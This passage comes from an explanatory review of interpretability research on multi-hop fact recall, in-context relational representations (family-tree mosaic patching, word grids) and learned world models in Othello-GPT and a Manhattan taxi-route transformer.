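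Evidence from Mistral 7B's activations supports the idea that the two groups differ at the first hop. The researchers used Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a placeholder in a separate prompt and lets the model continue writing. The continuation may name what the activation represents. Activations from the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" yielded the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

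The models scored about three times as high on a version of the test without these precautions. In 85% of the questions that Press and colleagues had used, the first and last entities occurred together at least once in a single public corpus. Filtering out such questions is only approximate for models whose training text is secret, but the strong results on some question types persisted when the researchers extended their search to the whole web through Google.

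The test could be stricter for OLMo 7B because its training data is public, including the order in which the model read it. The researchers checked 557 versions of the model saved at different points in training. For 110 questions, the model knew both single facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered only 13 of these correctly at any point, and in 12 of those it learned the single facts before the two-hop answer. The first and last entities had never appeared in the same training sequence, so memorising the pair can't account for these few successes.

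Larger models were only slightly better at latent reasoning, but writing out the steps helped a lot. GPT-4o combined 92.8% of the facts correctly when it could write out its reasoning and 7.6% when it could not.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without writing out any steps. A three-hop question has two unstated bridge entities. Greenblatt didn't use the SOCRATES questions, so his scores aren't directly comparable with the SOCRATES scores.

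### Facts that nobody has written about

Balesni and colleagues invented entities instead of searching for real ones that never appear together in text. They fine-tuned, or further trained, four finished models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) on statements about fictional people. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. No text on the internet connects Russ to Showing, so a model can name the city where Russ's spouse was born only by combining the two facts.

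The researchers made 693 chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the general procedure. For the other 243, the models learned the two facts from separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop question for the test.

The models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four performed at chance. Accuracy can miss partial progress, so the researchers also measured the probability that two of the models gave to the right city. Both gave it about the same probability as cities taken at random from the test set.

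Two attempts to help Llama 3 also failed. To make sure the facts weren't stored in the wrong order, the researchers trained only the lower layers on the first fact in each chain and only higher layers on the second. In the other attempt, they added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its 10th layer. The model learned to do this for the chains it trained on, but not for new ones.

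The models did have some success when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt stated them. Neither result is strong evidence that a model can chain facts from its weights. As Balesni and colleagues note, training on a single document teaches the model to predict Showing directly from Russ, the shortcut the design was meant to prevent. With both facts in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve either from memory.

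The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, likes the programming language Scala best, and relied on its existing knowledge that Martin Odersky created Scala. They built 17 such sets of facts, with links to countries, programming languages and other real things. The models recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the steps, well above chance.

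A score of 20% is modest, but the 65% limits how high it could go. No training text linked Nadia to Odersky, and a model that only guessed popular answers would not be expected to give different answers for different fictional people. This is among the clearest evidence that an ordinary large language model can combine two separately learned facts in its activations. It is much less clear why the same model fails completely when both facts are new.

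Balesni and colleagues propose that the result of the first lookup may be in the wrong form to start the second. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in the training requires the two representations of Hay to match. Writing out the steps solves the problem because the model outputs "Hay" as a word and then reads it back. But this bottleneck alone doesn't explain why a real second fact helps.

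### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest a reason, because researchers can control all of the models' training data. The results may not carry over to large models trained on ordinary text.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and other details. Each person also had one friend and one enemy, so a two-hop question could ask for the birthday of somebody's friend. A version of GPT-2 trained only on single-fact biographies recalled about 97% of the facts but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions. Models up to six times larger did no better.

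The researchers then divided the people into two groups, with each person's friends and enemies drawn from that person's own group. For one group only, they added training text that combined two relations. They tried nine training mixtures, which varied in wording and in whether the text named the friend in between. Afterwards they taught the model to answer two-hop questions about some of the people in the group with the added text and tested it on the rest.

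With the best mixture, the model answered 76% of two-hop questions about exposed people who were left out of this last stage. For the group that had appeared only in single-fact biographies, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with every mixture. Some mixtures damaged the model's memory for single facts about that group, which would be enough to cause failures. But memory damage can't fully explain the low accuracy, because under one mixture a Llama-style model recalled 99% of the single facts about those people and still answered only 1% of the two-hop questions.

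The wording of the training text made a surprising difference. Text that always named the friend in between, and so showed the steps, left accuracy at 2% even for exposed people. Text that combined the relations without naming the friend raised it to 54% in ordinary sentences and 71% in a structured format. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues infer that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than a general procedure for combining facts. A model following links in a network should be able to apply the same procedure to everyone.

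They also conclude that latent reasoning requires exposure to combined facts during training. Taken literally, that conflicts with the result on Nadia and Scala, since no text had combined facts about Nadia. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the first and second facts separately, and their results offer a way to reconcile the two findings.

They trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up symbols. Of these facts, 95% could also appear as parts of two-hop training examples ("practised" in the table), while the other 5% appeared only as single facts ("unpractised"). The last column gives the accuracy of a modified transformer that Zhang and colleagues designed after analysing the failures.

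| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Modified transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | eventually perfect | 100% |
| unpractised | practised | improves late in training | 97% |
| practised | unpractised | near chance | 97% |
| unpractised | unpractised | near chance | 84% |

Whether the standard model fails depends only on the second fact. Nadia's question belongs in the second row because its first fact is new, while its second is about a real programming language and presumably appeared in many combinations in the training data. The questions about Russ, Hay and Karmim and colleagues' unexposed people belong in the last row. The large models' results match the small model's pattern, although nobody has shown that they fail for the same reason.

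Zhang and colleagues traced the failure through the layers. By layer 5, the model had identified the bridge entity at the position of the first relation, whether or not it had practised the first fact. They then replaced the activation there with one for the same entity taken from a different single fact. Early in training, this swap usually made the model's answer wrong, but later the answer usually stayed correct. The model had come to represent the entity in the same way regardless of which fact it came from, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose as these representations became more consistent. This corresponds to several links arriving at one node in a semantic network.

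The model's trouble with two-hop questions starts above layer 5. When it answers a single-fact question, the lower layers have already found the answer, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. The researchers showed that a linear formula captures this conversion almost perfectly. For a two-hop question, however, the upper layers have to look up another fact about the bridge entity. They learn to do this for facts that occurred as second steps in training. A fact that never did is available only in the lower layers, where the model can retrieve it from a word in the text but not from a bridge entity it has just worked out.

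If this explanation is right, letting the model use the lower layers again should improve its performance. Zhang and colleagues built a looped transformer, the modified model in the table, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The top layers therefore process the bridge entity with the same weights that the bottom layers use for a word in the text. The entity's activation in layer 5 had almost no similarity to its ordinary layer 1 activation in the standard model, but the cosine similarity rose to 0.81 in the looped model (1 means the same direction). On questions in ordinary language, looped models reached 62% to 79% accuracy on the two types that had failed.

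In the standard model, a stored fact acts like a link that the model can follow only at a certain stage of processing. This doesn't rule out a semantic network, but it means that success on a question that needs several facts depends on where in the layers each fact is available.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model follows the links in sequence, Texas should become readable in lower layers than Austin in the Dallas question, and in longer questions each entity should become readable after the one it depends on. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four hops. They used questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and in each single-fact part, and applied Patchscopes layer by layer to find where each entity first became readable.

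The next table shows the average earliest layer at which the first bridge entity and the final answer appear. The bridge entity is read at the last token of the question's subject (Dallas, in the example), and the final answer is read at the last token of the question. A lower number means the entity appears sooner.

| Number of hops | GPT-J: first bridge | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: first bridge | Llama 3: answer |
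|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On two-hop questions, both models show the expected order, so these results don't contradict the Dallas case. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They also use the term when the answer appears before a later bridge, as in three-hop questions, where Llama 3's answer appeared at layer 4.64 on average and the second bridge at 7.41. By their count, inversion becomes more common with more hops, and a few extreme questions don't explain it.

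GPT-J's averages show weaker evidence of inversion. Its answer came after the first bridge at every question length, and on three-hop questions it came only about a fifth of a layer before the second bridge. The strongest evidence of inversion therefore comes from one model's results on the longest questions.

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by extending the process that Geva and colleagues found for single facts, in which early layers add many facts about the subject and attention later picks one out. In their version, called recall and extract, the early layers bring up entities from several hops at once, each with some probability. This happens partly at the subject, as its activation changes from layer to layer, and partly at later words, where the accumulated context makes some answers more likely before the model has worked out every bridge. Attention in deeper layers then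 selects the answer from the recalled entities. On this view, the sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin is only the most probable of several overlapping routes.

Liu and colleagues' method of reading the activations could exaggerate the effect. They acknowledge that Patchscopes output from the lowest layers is noisy, and it may contain an entity's name by accident. Because they record the earliest layer where an entity appears, one false match in layer 2 counts even if the entity is absent from the next ten layers. They therefore repeated the analysis after filtering out doubtful output, and the inversion on Llama 3's four-hop questions remained.

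A second difficulty remains after filtering. Patchscopes runs the model again on the copied activation, so the later layers can do further work before the model outputs a word. Those layers might be able to complete the final step from only a rough description of the answer. "Readable at layer 4" would then mean that the model can get from that activation to the answer, not that it had already found the answer at that layer. An early reading could also be a guess. The words "the capital of the country" make some cities likely before the model has identified the country, and the researchers chose their questions by whether the model answered correctly, not by whether the first and last entities had appeared together in the training data.

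Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early recall affects the answer, by replacing activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject (activation patching). In GPT-J, disturbing the lower layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than disturbing them at the subject, and the effect increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3, disturbing them at the last few tokens had a much smaller effect than at the subject. So the inversion is clearest in Llama 3, the model whose answers depend least on those early activations.

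In the questions that a model got wrong despite knowing every fact, the later entities were harder to read in the lower layers, and the correct answer often failed to stand out even in layers near the end. This fits recall and extract, but an interrupted sequence of lookups would produce similar results. Applying the Texas-to-California swap to a middle bridge in a four-hop question would separate the two explanations. If the model follows the links, replacing that entity should change every later one to match, but if it recalls the answer from the question as a whole, the original answer should often remain.

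## When a prompt describes new relations, does the model build a graph of them?

The questions about Dallas and "Imagine" drew on facts in the models' weights. A prompt can also supply the facts, as in "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." A model asked for Alice's granddaughter can't have memorized the answer, because the family is made up. This removes the main difficulty with two-hop questions about real people and places. It also leaves fewer places to look for a graph, since all the model's information about this family has to be in the activations it computes for those two sentences.

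In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied these activations in 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether language models form something like a cognitive map from a short text. Psychologists use that term for an internal representation that lets an animal plan a route it has never taken.

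### Three people and two sentences

Each prompt names three entities and states two relations. The 14 settings cover family trees, orderings (such as by age, height or compass direction), networks of genes or neurons that activate or suppress one another, and equivalence. The model must answer in one word, so it can't write out any steps. The prompts include no worked examples. In the family setting, the instructions state that everyone is female and tell the model to keep track of who is related to whom.

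Models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer relations that the prompt left unstated, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. This is evidence against the simplest text-transformation account, but not against one that allows patterns with blanks for names. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that the model builds a graph.

The researchers examined the model's activations using what they call mosaic experiments, which build on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt. They ran the model on two or more prompts and recorded its activations at every layer for each token in the stated relations. They then combined parts of these recordings into a new set of activations, the mosaic, and asked the model a question while holding the activations for the two sentences at the mosaic's values. This is a form of activation patching that replaces a token's activations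 in all layers at once. They ran each experiment 50 times with different names.

The model itself answers from the mosaic, so there is no need to train a probe. The main experiments also don't fit a mapping between the model and an algorithm, so they avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues demonstrated, in which the match between the two comes from the mapping rather than the model.

### Names and roles

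A model might record that Beth is Alice's daughter by adding the attribute "has mother Alice" to the activation at "Beth", which Qin and colleagues call attribute tagging. Models add stored facts about the Space Needle to the activation at its name in a similar way. Alternatively, the model might represent the family's structure without names (a woman has a daughter, who has a daughter) and attach a name to each role.

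To separate these hypotheses, the researchers recorded activations for a second family, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." They then replaced the activations for the first "Beth" in Alice's family with those for the first "Eve". If models use attribute tags, the swap should carry over the tag "has mother Daisy". If models bind names to roles, Eve should take Beth's role and have Alice as her mother. Gemma 3 27B, which the paper uses for its main examples, answered "Alice", and the swap barely raised the probability of "Daisy".

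More surprisingly, the model also answered that Eve's daughter is Carol, even though the activations for the second sentence still came from "Beth has daughter Carol", which doesn't mention Eve. The table compares three accounts of what the mosaic might contain, all of which predict the answer "Alice".

| Possible content of the mosaic | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter | Alice's granddaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
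| The words in order: "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol." | Alice | no answer | no answer |
| Two mother–daughter pairs, joined only by a shared name | Alice | no answer | no answer |
| Three roles, with the middle one common to both sentences | Alice | Carol | Carol |
| Gemma 3 27B's answers | Alice | Carol | Carol |

Only the account with three roles fits all the answers. In that account, Beth and Eve now belong to the same role, which also explains why the model split its probability between them when asked for Alice's daughter. The pattern held in every setting and every model that could do the underlying task.

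Two further experiments tested whether the "roles" are really positions in the text. In the first, the researchers swapped the activations for Alice and Beth, so that each name received the other's position signal. In the second, they added spaces to record each name at the other's usual token position. The answers hardly changed in either experiment.

"Role" may still suggest more than the experiments show. The label the model attaches to Beth could simply be "the second person mentioned", because a label for order of introduction would also move with the activations in all these swaps. That would be enough for a node in a graph, which only has to be the same thing in both sentences. But it would differ from what Hinton's family-tree network learned, where one unit encoded a person's generation.

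### Adding a role to a name

The simplest way to attach a name to a role is to add two vectors. If *a*(*n*, *s*) is the activation for name *n* in role *s*, then

a(n, s) ≈ name(n) + role(s)

This predicts that moving a person from one role to another changes the activation by the same amount, whoever the person is. Qin and colleagues measured the change on Daisy, who comes first in "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona" and last in "Fiona has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Daisy":

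δ = a(Daisy, last) − a(Daisy, first) ≈ role(last) − role(first)

They then added δ to Alice's activations in the original family and subtracted it from Carol's. If the formula is right, Alice's new activation is

a(Alice, first) + δ ≈ name(Alice) + role(last)

and Carol correspondingly moves to the first role. The model should then answer as if Carol were the grandmother and Alice the granddaughter, and in most models and settings it did.

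This result is hard to explain if a model has a separate cue for each name, since a difference measured on Daisy should then have no useful effect when applied to Alice. It shows that the part of the activation that represents the role is shared across people, as the relational account requires.

Some of the ordering tasks were exceptions, including all three that involve spatial relations such as "east of". The researchers suspect that tokens after each name hold copies of the same information, and that the edit doesn't change those copies. Two of the equivalence settings can't test the formula, because if *x* equals *y* and *y* equals *z*, exchanging *x* and *z* makes no difference.

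### Links or locations

To answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, a model has to combine two relations. It could store them as separate links and combine them when the question arrives. Or it could combine them while processing the sentences and give each person a location in a kind of coordinate system, with Carol two generations below Alice. Paccanaro and Hinton's method for family relationships is related to the second approach.

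Qin and colleagues compared the original family with one in which "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Here, Carol is Alice's sister. They copied the activations for "has daughter Carol" from the second family into the first. If the model stores links, the copied activations record only that Carol is Beth's daughter, which is true in both families, so the model should still identify Carol as Alice's granddaughter. If it stores locations, it should now identify Carol as Alice's sister.

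The answers generally matched the links across settings and models, so the models seem to combine the relations mainly when they process the question. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a different result in small models' weights, where distances between embeddings let a model skip the intermediate steps.

The family trees also produced the clearest deviations. When the researchers copied in the opposite direction, from the grandmother's family into the sisters' family, Gemma 3 27B's answers to two of the four reported questions matched the family that the copied part came from, and its answer to another matched the family that received it. The copy also disrupted the answer about Beth being Carol's mother, although both prompts state that relation.

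A location explains this disruption more easily than a leftover link does. The copied activations would place Carol two generations below Alice, while the rest of the mosaic places Beth one generation above Alice. Beth and Carol would then be three generations apart, too far to be mother and daughter.

Llama 3.1 70B deviated even when the copying went in the original direction. Its activations at the second "daughter" depended on both relations, while those at "Carol" depended mainly on the most recent one. The models may therefore hold both links and locations. Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which of the two a model uses for a given question.

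### A false memory that works one way

After finding the right role, a model still has to produce a name. It does this through attention, which computes a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token at each layer. The key determines which later tokens retrieve information from that position, and the value is that information.

Answering "Who is Beth's mother?" should therefore require two kinds of lookup. The first goes from Beth's name to her role, and needs a pair with the name in the key and the role in the value. The second goes from her mother's role to the name "Alice", and needs a pair with the role in the key and the name in the value. So names should matter first in the keys and later in the values.

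The researchers tested this by replacing keys or values with averages over 100 prompts that used different names, which erased the original names. The models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but not with the opposite arrangement. The researchers then erased names from more of the remaining keys and values, choosing at each step those that seemed to matter least. In Gemma 3 27B, performance on the family questions held up until names remained in only about 200 keys and values, or roughly 1% of the total. Some other settings needed more, up to about 11% for the gene networks.

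Finally, they replaced the values that lead from Alice's role to her name with the corresponding values for Daisy. The model still answered that Alice's daughter is Beth, but it now answered that Beth's mother is Daisy. No consistent family tree contains both answers. The model needs the altered values to name Beth's mother. When asked about Alice's daughter, it starts from the name "Alice" and uses keys that the edit didn't change.

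In a drawing of a semantic network, each node has one label, which the reader can use to find the node or to name it. These models use separate records for finding a node and naming it. The two records normally agree because the model computes both from the same sentence.

The keys and values that survived the erasing are enough to answer the questions, but the model may not need them, because at some stages the discarded ones could also support the answers. In some of the ordering tasks, similar edits did not have the predicted effect, perhaps because copies of the edited information remained elsewhere.

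### What longer prompts could add

The prompts are very small. In the family setting, each of the two relations is either "daughter" or "mother", which gives four possible structures. A model could handle these with four narrow rules, so the heuristics account remains possible for this step even if names and roles are separate. Ten relations would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, structures, and a separate rule for each would be much less plausible. A procedure that follows links could handle all of them by repeating the same step.

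The second sentence also always begins with the person named at the end of the first. A harder prompt would scramble the order of the relations or mix in other families. The longer chains could show whether the model passes through each person on the way. The mosaics show that the answer about Alice and Carol depends on two separately stored links, but Qin and colleagues did not trace how the model joins them.

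The findings apply to the larger models. Smaller models often failed the task even with their normal activations, so their answers from a mosaic are hard to interpret.

### Activations in the shape of a grid

A prompt can also imply a graph without stating any relation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They moved repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour and gave the resulting long sequence of words to Llama 3.1 8B. Any neighbour of the last word is a valid next word.

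For each word, the researchers averaged the activations from its recent occurrences, then plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the sequence got longer, the plot came to look like the grid. They measured the match with the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar activations:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the average activation for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and that this allows it to make valid predictions.

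The model retains what it learned in training alongside the new structure. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the usual Monday-to-Sunday order still dominated the activations, and the shuffled order appeared only in weaker directions. The model nevertheless followed the shuffled order once it had seen enough of the sequence.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit uses two kinds of attention head to copy from earlier in the text. Previous-token heads add information about each word's predecessor to its activation. Induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word earlier, and predict it again. If "bird" followed "apple" once, it is a valid prediction whenever "apple" appears again, so the model can do well without a map of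 the grid.

Arditi tested this by switching off attention heads in the same model. With all its heads on, the model put about 90% of its probability on valid words. That share fell to about 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads, and to about 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 other heads at random left it at about 85%.

The grid shape survived the loss of the induction heads, even though the predictions had become much worse. It disappeared when Arditi switched off the previous-token heads. A small calculation suggests why. Give each word a random vector *e*ᵢ and add the average of its neighbours' vectors, where *N*(*i*) is the set of neighbours:

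ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σ eⱼ, summed over j in N(i)

Plotting the results already gives a clear grid. Each word in the sequence comes right after one of its neighbours, so the previous-token heads mix neighbours in roughly this way. The grid could therefore be a by-product of copying.

This explanation has gaps. Previous-token heads work from the start of the sequence, yet the grid appears only late, and real heads transform the information they move instead of just adding it. Park and colleagues had also compared the model with a simple formula for copying and found that the model's accuracy rose along a different curve, but the formula assumes perfect copying after one or two occurrences. In a preliminary experiment, they found that changes along the plotted directions affected the model's predictions. A more decisive test would use pairs that have occurred in only one order. If the sequence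 contains "apple bird" but never "bird apple", a model can't predict "apple" after "bird" by copying a past successor, but it can by using a map of the grid.

### A map that the model often fails to use

If the grid is a by-product of copying, a model should have trouble using it for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. They call a representation inert if it can be read from the activations but has no causal effect on the response. They used grids of 16 or 25 words, as well as lines, where each word has at most two neighbours.

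One experiment varied only whether the prediction was delayed. In one version, the model continued the word sequence directly. In the other, the sequence was in the user's message and the model gave the next word in its reply, after a few intervening tokens. The models did well when they continued directly and struggled after the delay, although the grid or line was about equally clear in the activations in both versions.

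In the other experiment, the prompt followed the word sequence with up to ten examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two places below it on the grid. The models then had to apply the rule to a word that the examples had not used. Accuracy was low overall and reached about 40% on the smaller grid. For the rule "one place below", this is little better than the 33% a model would get by choosing a neighbour at random. But for "two places below", a neighbour is always the wrong answer, so 40% suggests that the models made some use of the grid's structure.

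When the prompt instead listed each word with its coordinates, the models did much better, and some exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. So they could learn the rule, but they had difficulty using a layout that they had to infer from the sequence. The activations for words in the examples also reflected the grid less well than the activations for words in the sequence.

Models that write out their reasoning had similar trouble. Lepori and colleagues gave the task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt included the coordinates. All four models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

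The family prompts and the word grids differ in two ways that could explain the contrasting results. "Alice has daughter Beth" states the type and direction of a relation in familiar words, whereas a word sequence never states that one word is above another, so the model would have to infer this from which words follow which. The grids are also much larger. A 16-word grid has 24 neighbouring pairs and a 25-word grid has 40, while a family has only two relations. The improvement with explicit coordinates suggests that stating the structure matters a great deal, but nobody has yet run mosaic experiments on families with 40 links.

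### From the prompt to the weights

The word grids are weak evidence for a semantic network, because their links have no type and the activations mainly reflect how near two words are, much as priming does. The family experiments are much stronger evidence, because they show nodes that don't depend on names, and links with a type and a direction that the model combines to answer questions. Edits to the names and roles mostly change the answers as predicted. The larger models also still answer correctly when random strings replace the names, although the edits to the family trees used only ordinary names. For a small family in a prompt, this is good evidence for most of the four-part claim. The main gap is the third part, because no experiment has shown the model moving from one link to the next.

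The model builds Alice's family from the prompt, and a different prompt could make Carol the grandmother, so the weights need not contain a network of the same kind. They must still contain the ability to build such a structure, along with some general knowledge about relations. For example, neither sentence in the prompt states that a daughter's daughter is a granddaughter, so the model must have learned that in training. Similarly, a person who knows how kinship works can draw a family tree from a description of people they don't know.

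Some evidence also suggests that models handle stored facts differently from relations given in a prompt. Experiments on stored facts suggest that models attach attributes to an entity's activation, but the swap between Beth and Eve ruled out that arrangement for relations in a prompt. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented people had some success at combining two facts in the prompt, but performed at chance when both facts were new and only in the weights.

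Answering whether an oxynotel has wings requires both the category given in the prompt and the model's stored knowledge about that category. A mosaic experiment could test whether the model connects the two. It would record the model's activations on two prompts, one saying that an oxynotel is a bird and the other that it is a fish, then swap only the activations that represent the category. If the model attaches the new node to its stored knowledge, its answers about wings, gills and eggs should all change to match the swapped category.

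## Can a model trained only on sequences of moves recover the world behind them?

The prompts about Alice's family named the people and stated their relations, but a list of moves in a game or turns in a taxi ride doesn't give the position on the board or the intersection the taxi has reached. A model that represents either must have inferred it from the list. Researchers like such lists because they know exactly what world produced them and can compare it with what they find in the model. A street map is also close to a semantic network, with intersections as nodes and labelled links that record, for example, that going north from one intersection leads to another.

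Almost all the models here are small transformers that researchers trained from scratch on one domain.

### A board that appears in no transcript

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

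Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and nothing in the input described the rules or the layout of the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

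Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Small two-layer networks got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained model. To test whether the model uses this board information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

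The failure of linear probes left a doubt, because a more flexible probe may compute part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this failure to the labels. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so the relevant fact about a disc at each turn is whether it belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe can't follow the label "black" because it switches between "mine" and "yours" at every turn. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe could read the board, and simple vector arithmetic along the probe's directions changed the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later repeated the board test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching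 their features to the board.

A model can represent the board without using a compact algorithm to compute it. Later work on Othello-GPT's individual neurons found many local rules. One neuron responds when the last move was A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the model then correct the result. The researchers' best guess was that the model relies on a large collection of such rules, although they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm. If they are right, the model works out the board with heuristics and then uses the result as a world model, so the heuristics and world-model accounts describe different stages of the same process.

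### Why legal moves prove little

Othello-GPT's moves were almost always legal, which was part of the original case that it had a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a near-perfect record of legal moves can prove little about whether a model has one.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" introduces a game called cumulative Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column still has room. A model that ignores the game so far and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but nearly all its moves are legal because columns are rarely full. On a board with 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

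Very different boards can allow the same next moves, so a test that checks only the next move can't show whether a model distinguishes them. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that for any two distinct states of such a world, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, though that sequence may be long. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest such sequence has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both boards.

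Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a small threshold, usually 1%.

The **compression test** takes two different sequences of moves that lead to the same state, such as two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations after the first sequence and check them after the second, and the pair fails if the model rejects any of them.

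The **distinction test** takes two sequences that lead to different states. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and *M* the set of continuations that the model accepts only after the first sequence. Then

recall = |B ∩ M| / |B|

Recall is the share of real differences that appear in the model's behaviour, and precision is the share of differences in the model's behaviour that are real. The Connect-4 model that always outputs 1/7 has a recall of zero because it accepts every continuation of every sequence.

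### A taxi model of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main test used a street graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride in the training data lists an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end token. The researchers made three sets of rides:

- **Shortest paths** between the start and end points of real taxi rides (2.9 million rides).
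- **Noisy shortest paths**, which are shortest after random changes to the length of each street, as traffic might cause (31 million rides).
- **Random walks** through the streets (91 million rides).

They trained transformers built like GPT-2 on each set. The best model for shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and the best models for the other two had 1.5 billion. All three did very well by the usual standards. For pairs of origins and destinations that weren't in the training data, 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest path.

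The new tests gave different results. In the last two rows of the table, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, as might happen when a street is closed, but the taxi could always still reach its destination. In the "worst-case" row, the replacement was always the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
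|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction: recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid rides, 75% worst-case detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |

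A driver with a map can find another route after an unexpected turn. In the detour test from the comparison of accounts, two of the models almost never could, even when only one turn in ten was changed at random. The text-transformation and heuristics accounts predict this failure. The random-walk model did much better, but it still failed the compression test on half of the route pairs.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each model's rides. They sampled 6,400 rides per model and traced each through the real streets for as long as possible, adding an imaginary street only when a turn had no real street to follow. The map from the random-walk model had streets with physically impossible direction labels and others that would have to pass above the rest of the city. Occasional errors in otherwise correct rides didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers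 corrupted rides from the true map at the same rate, the reconstruction looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

### Reading the map from the inside

All of these tests except the probe judge a model by its output. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) examines the internals of the same random-walk model and argues that the model contains a good map but often fails to locate the taxi on it.

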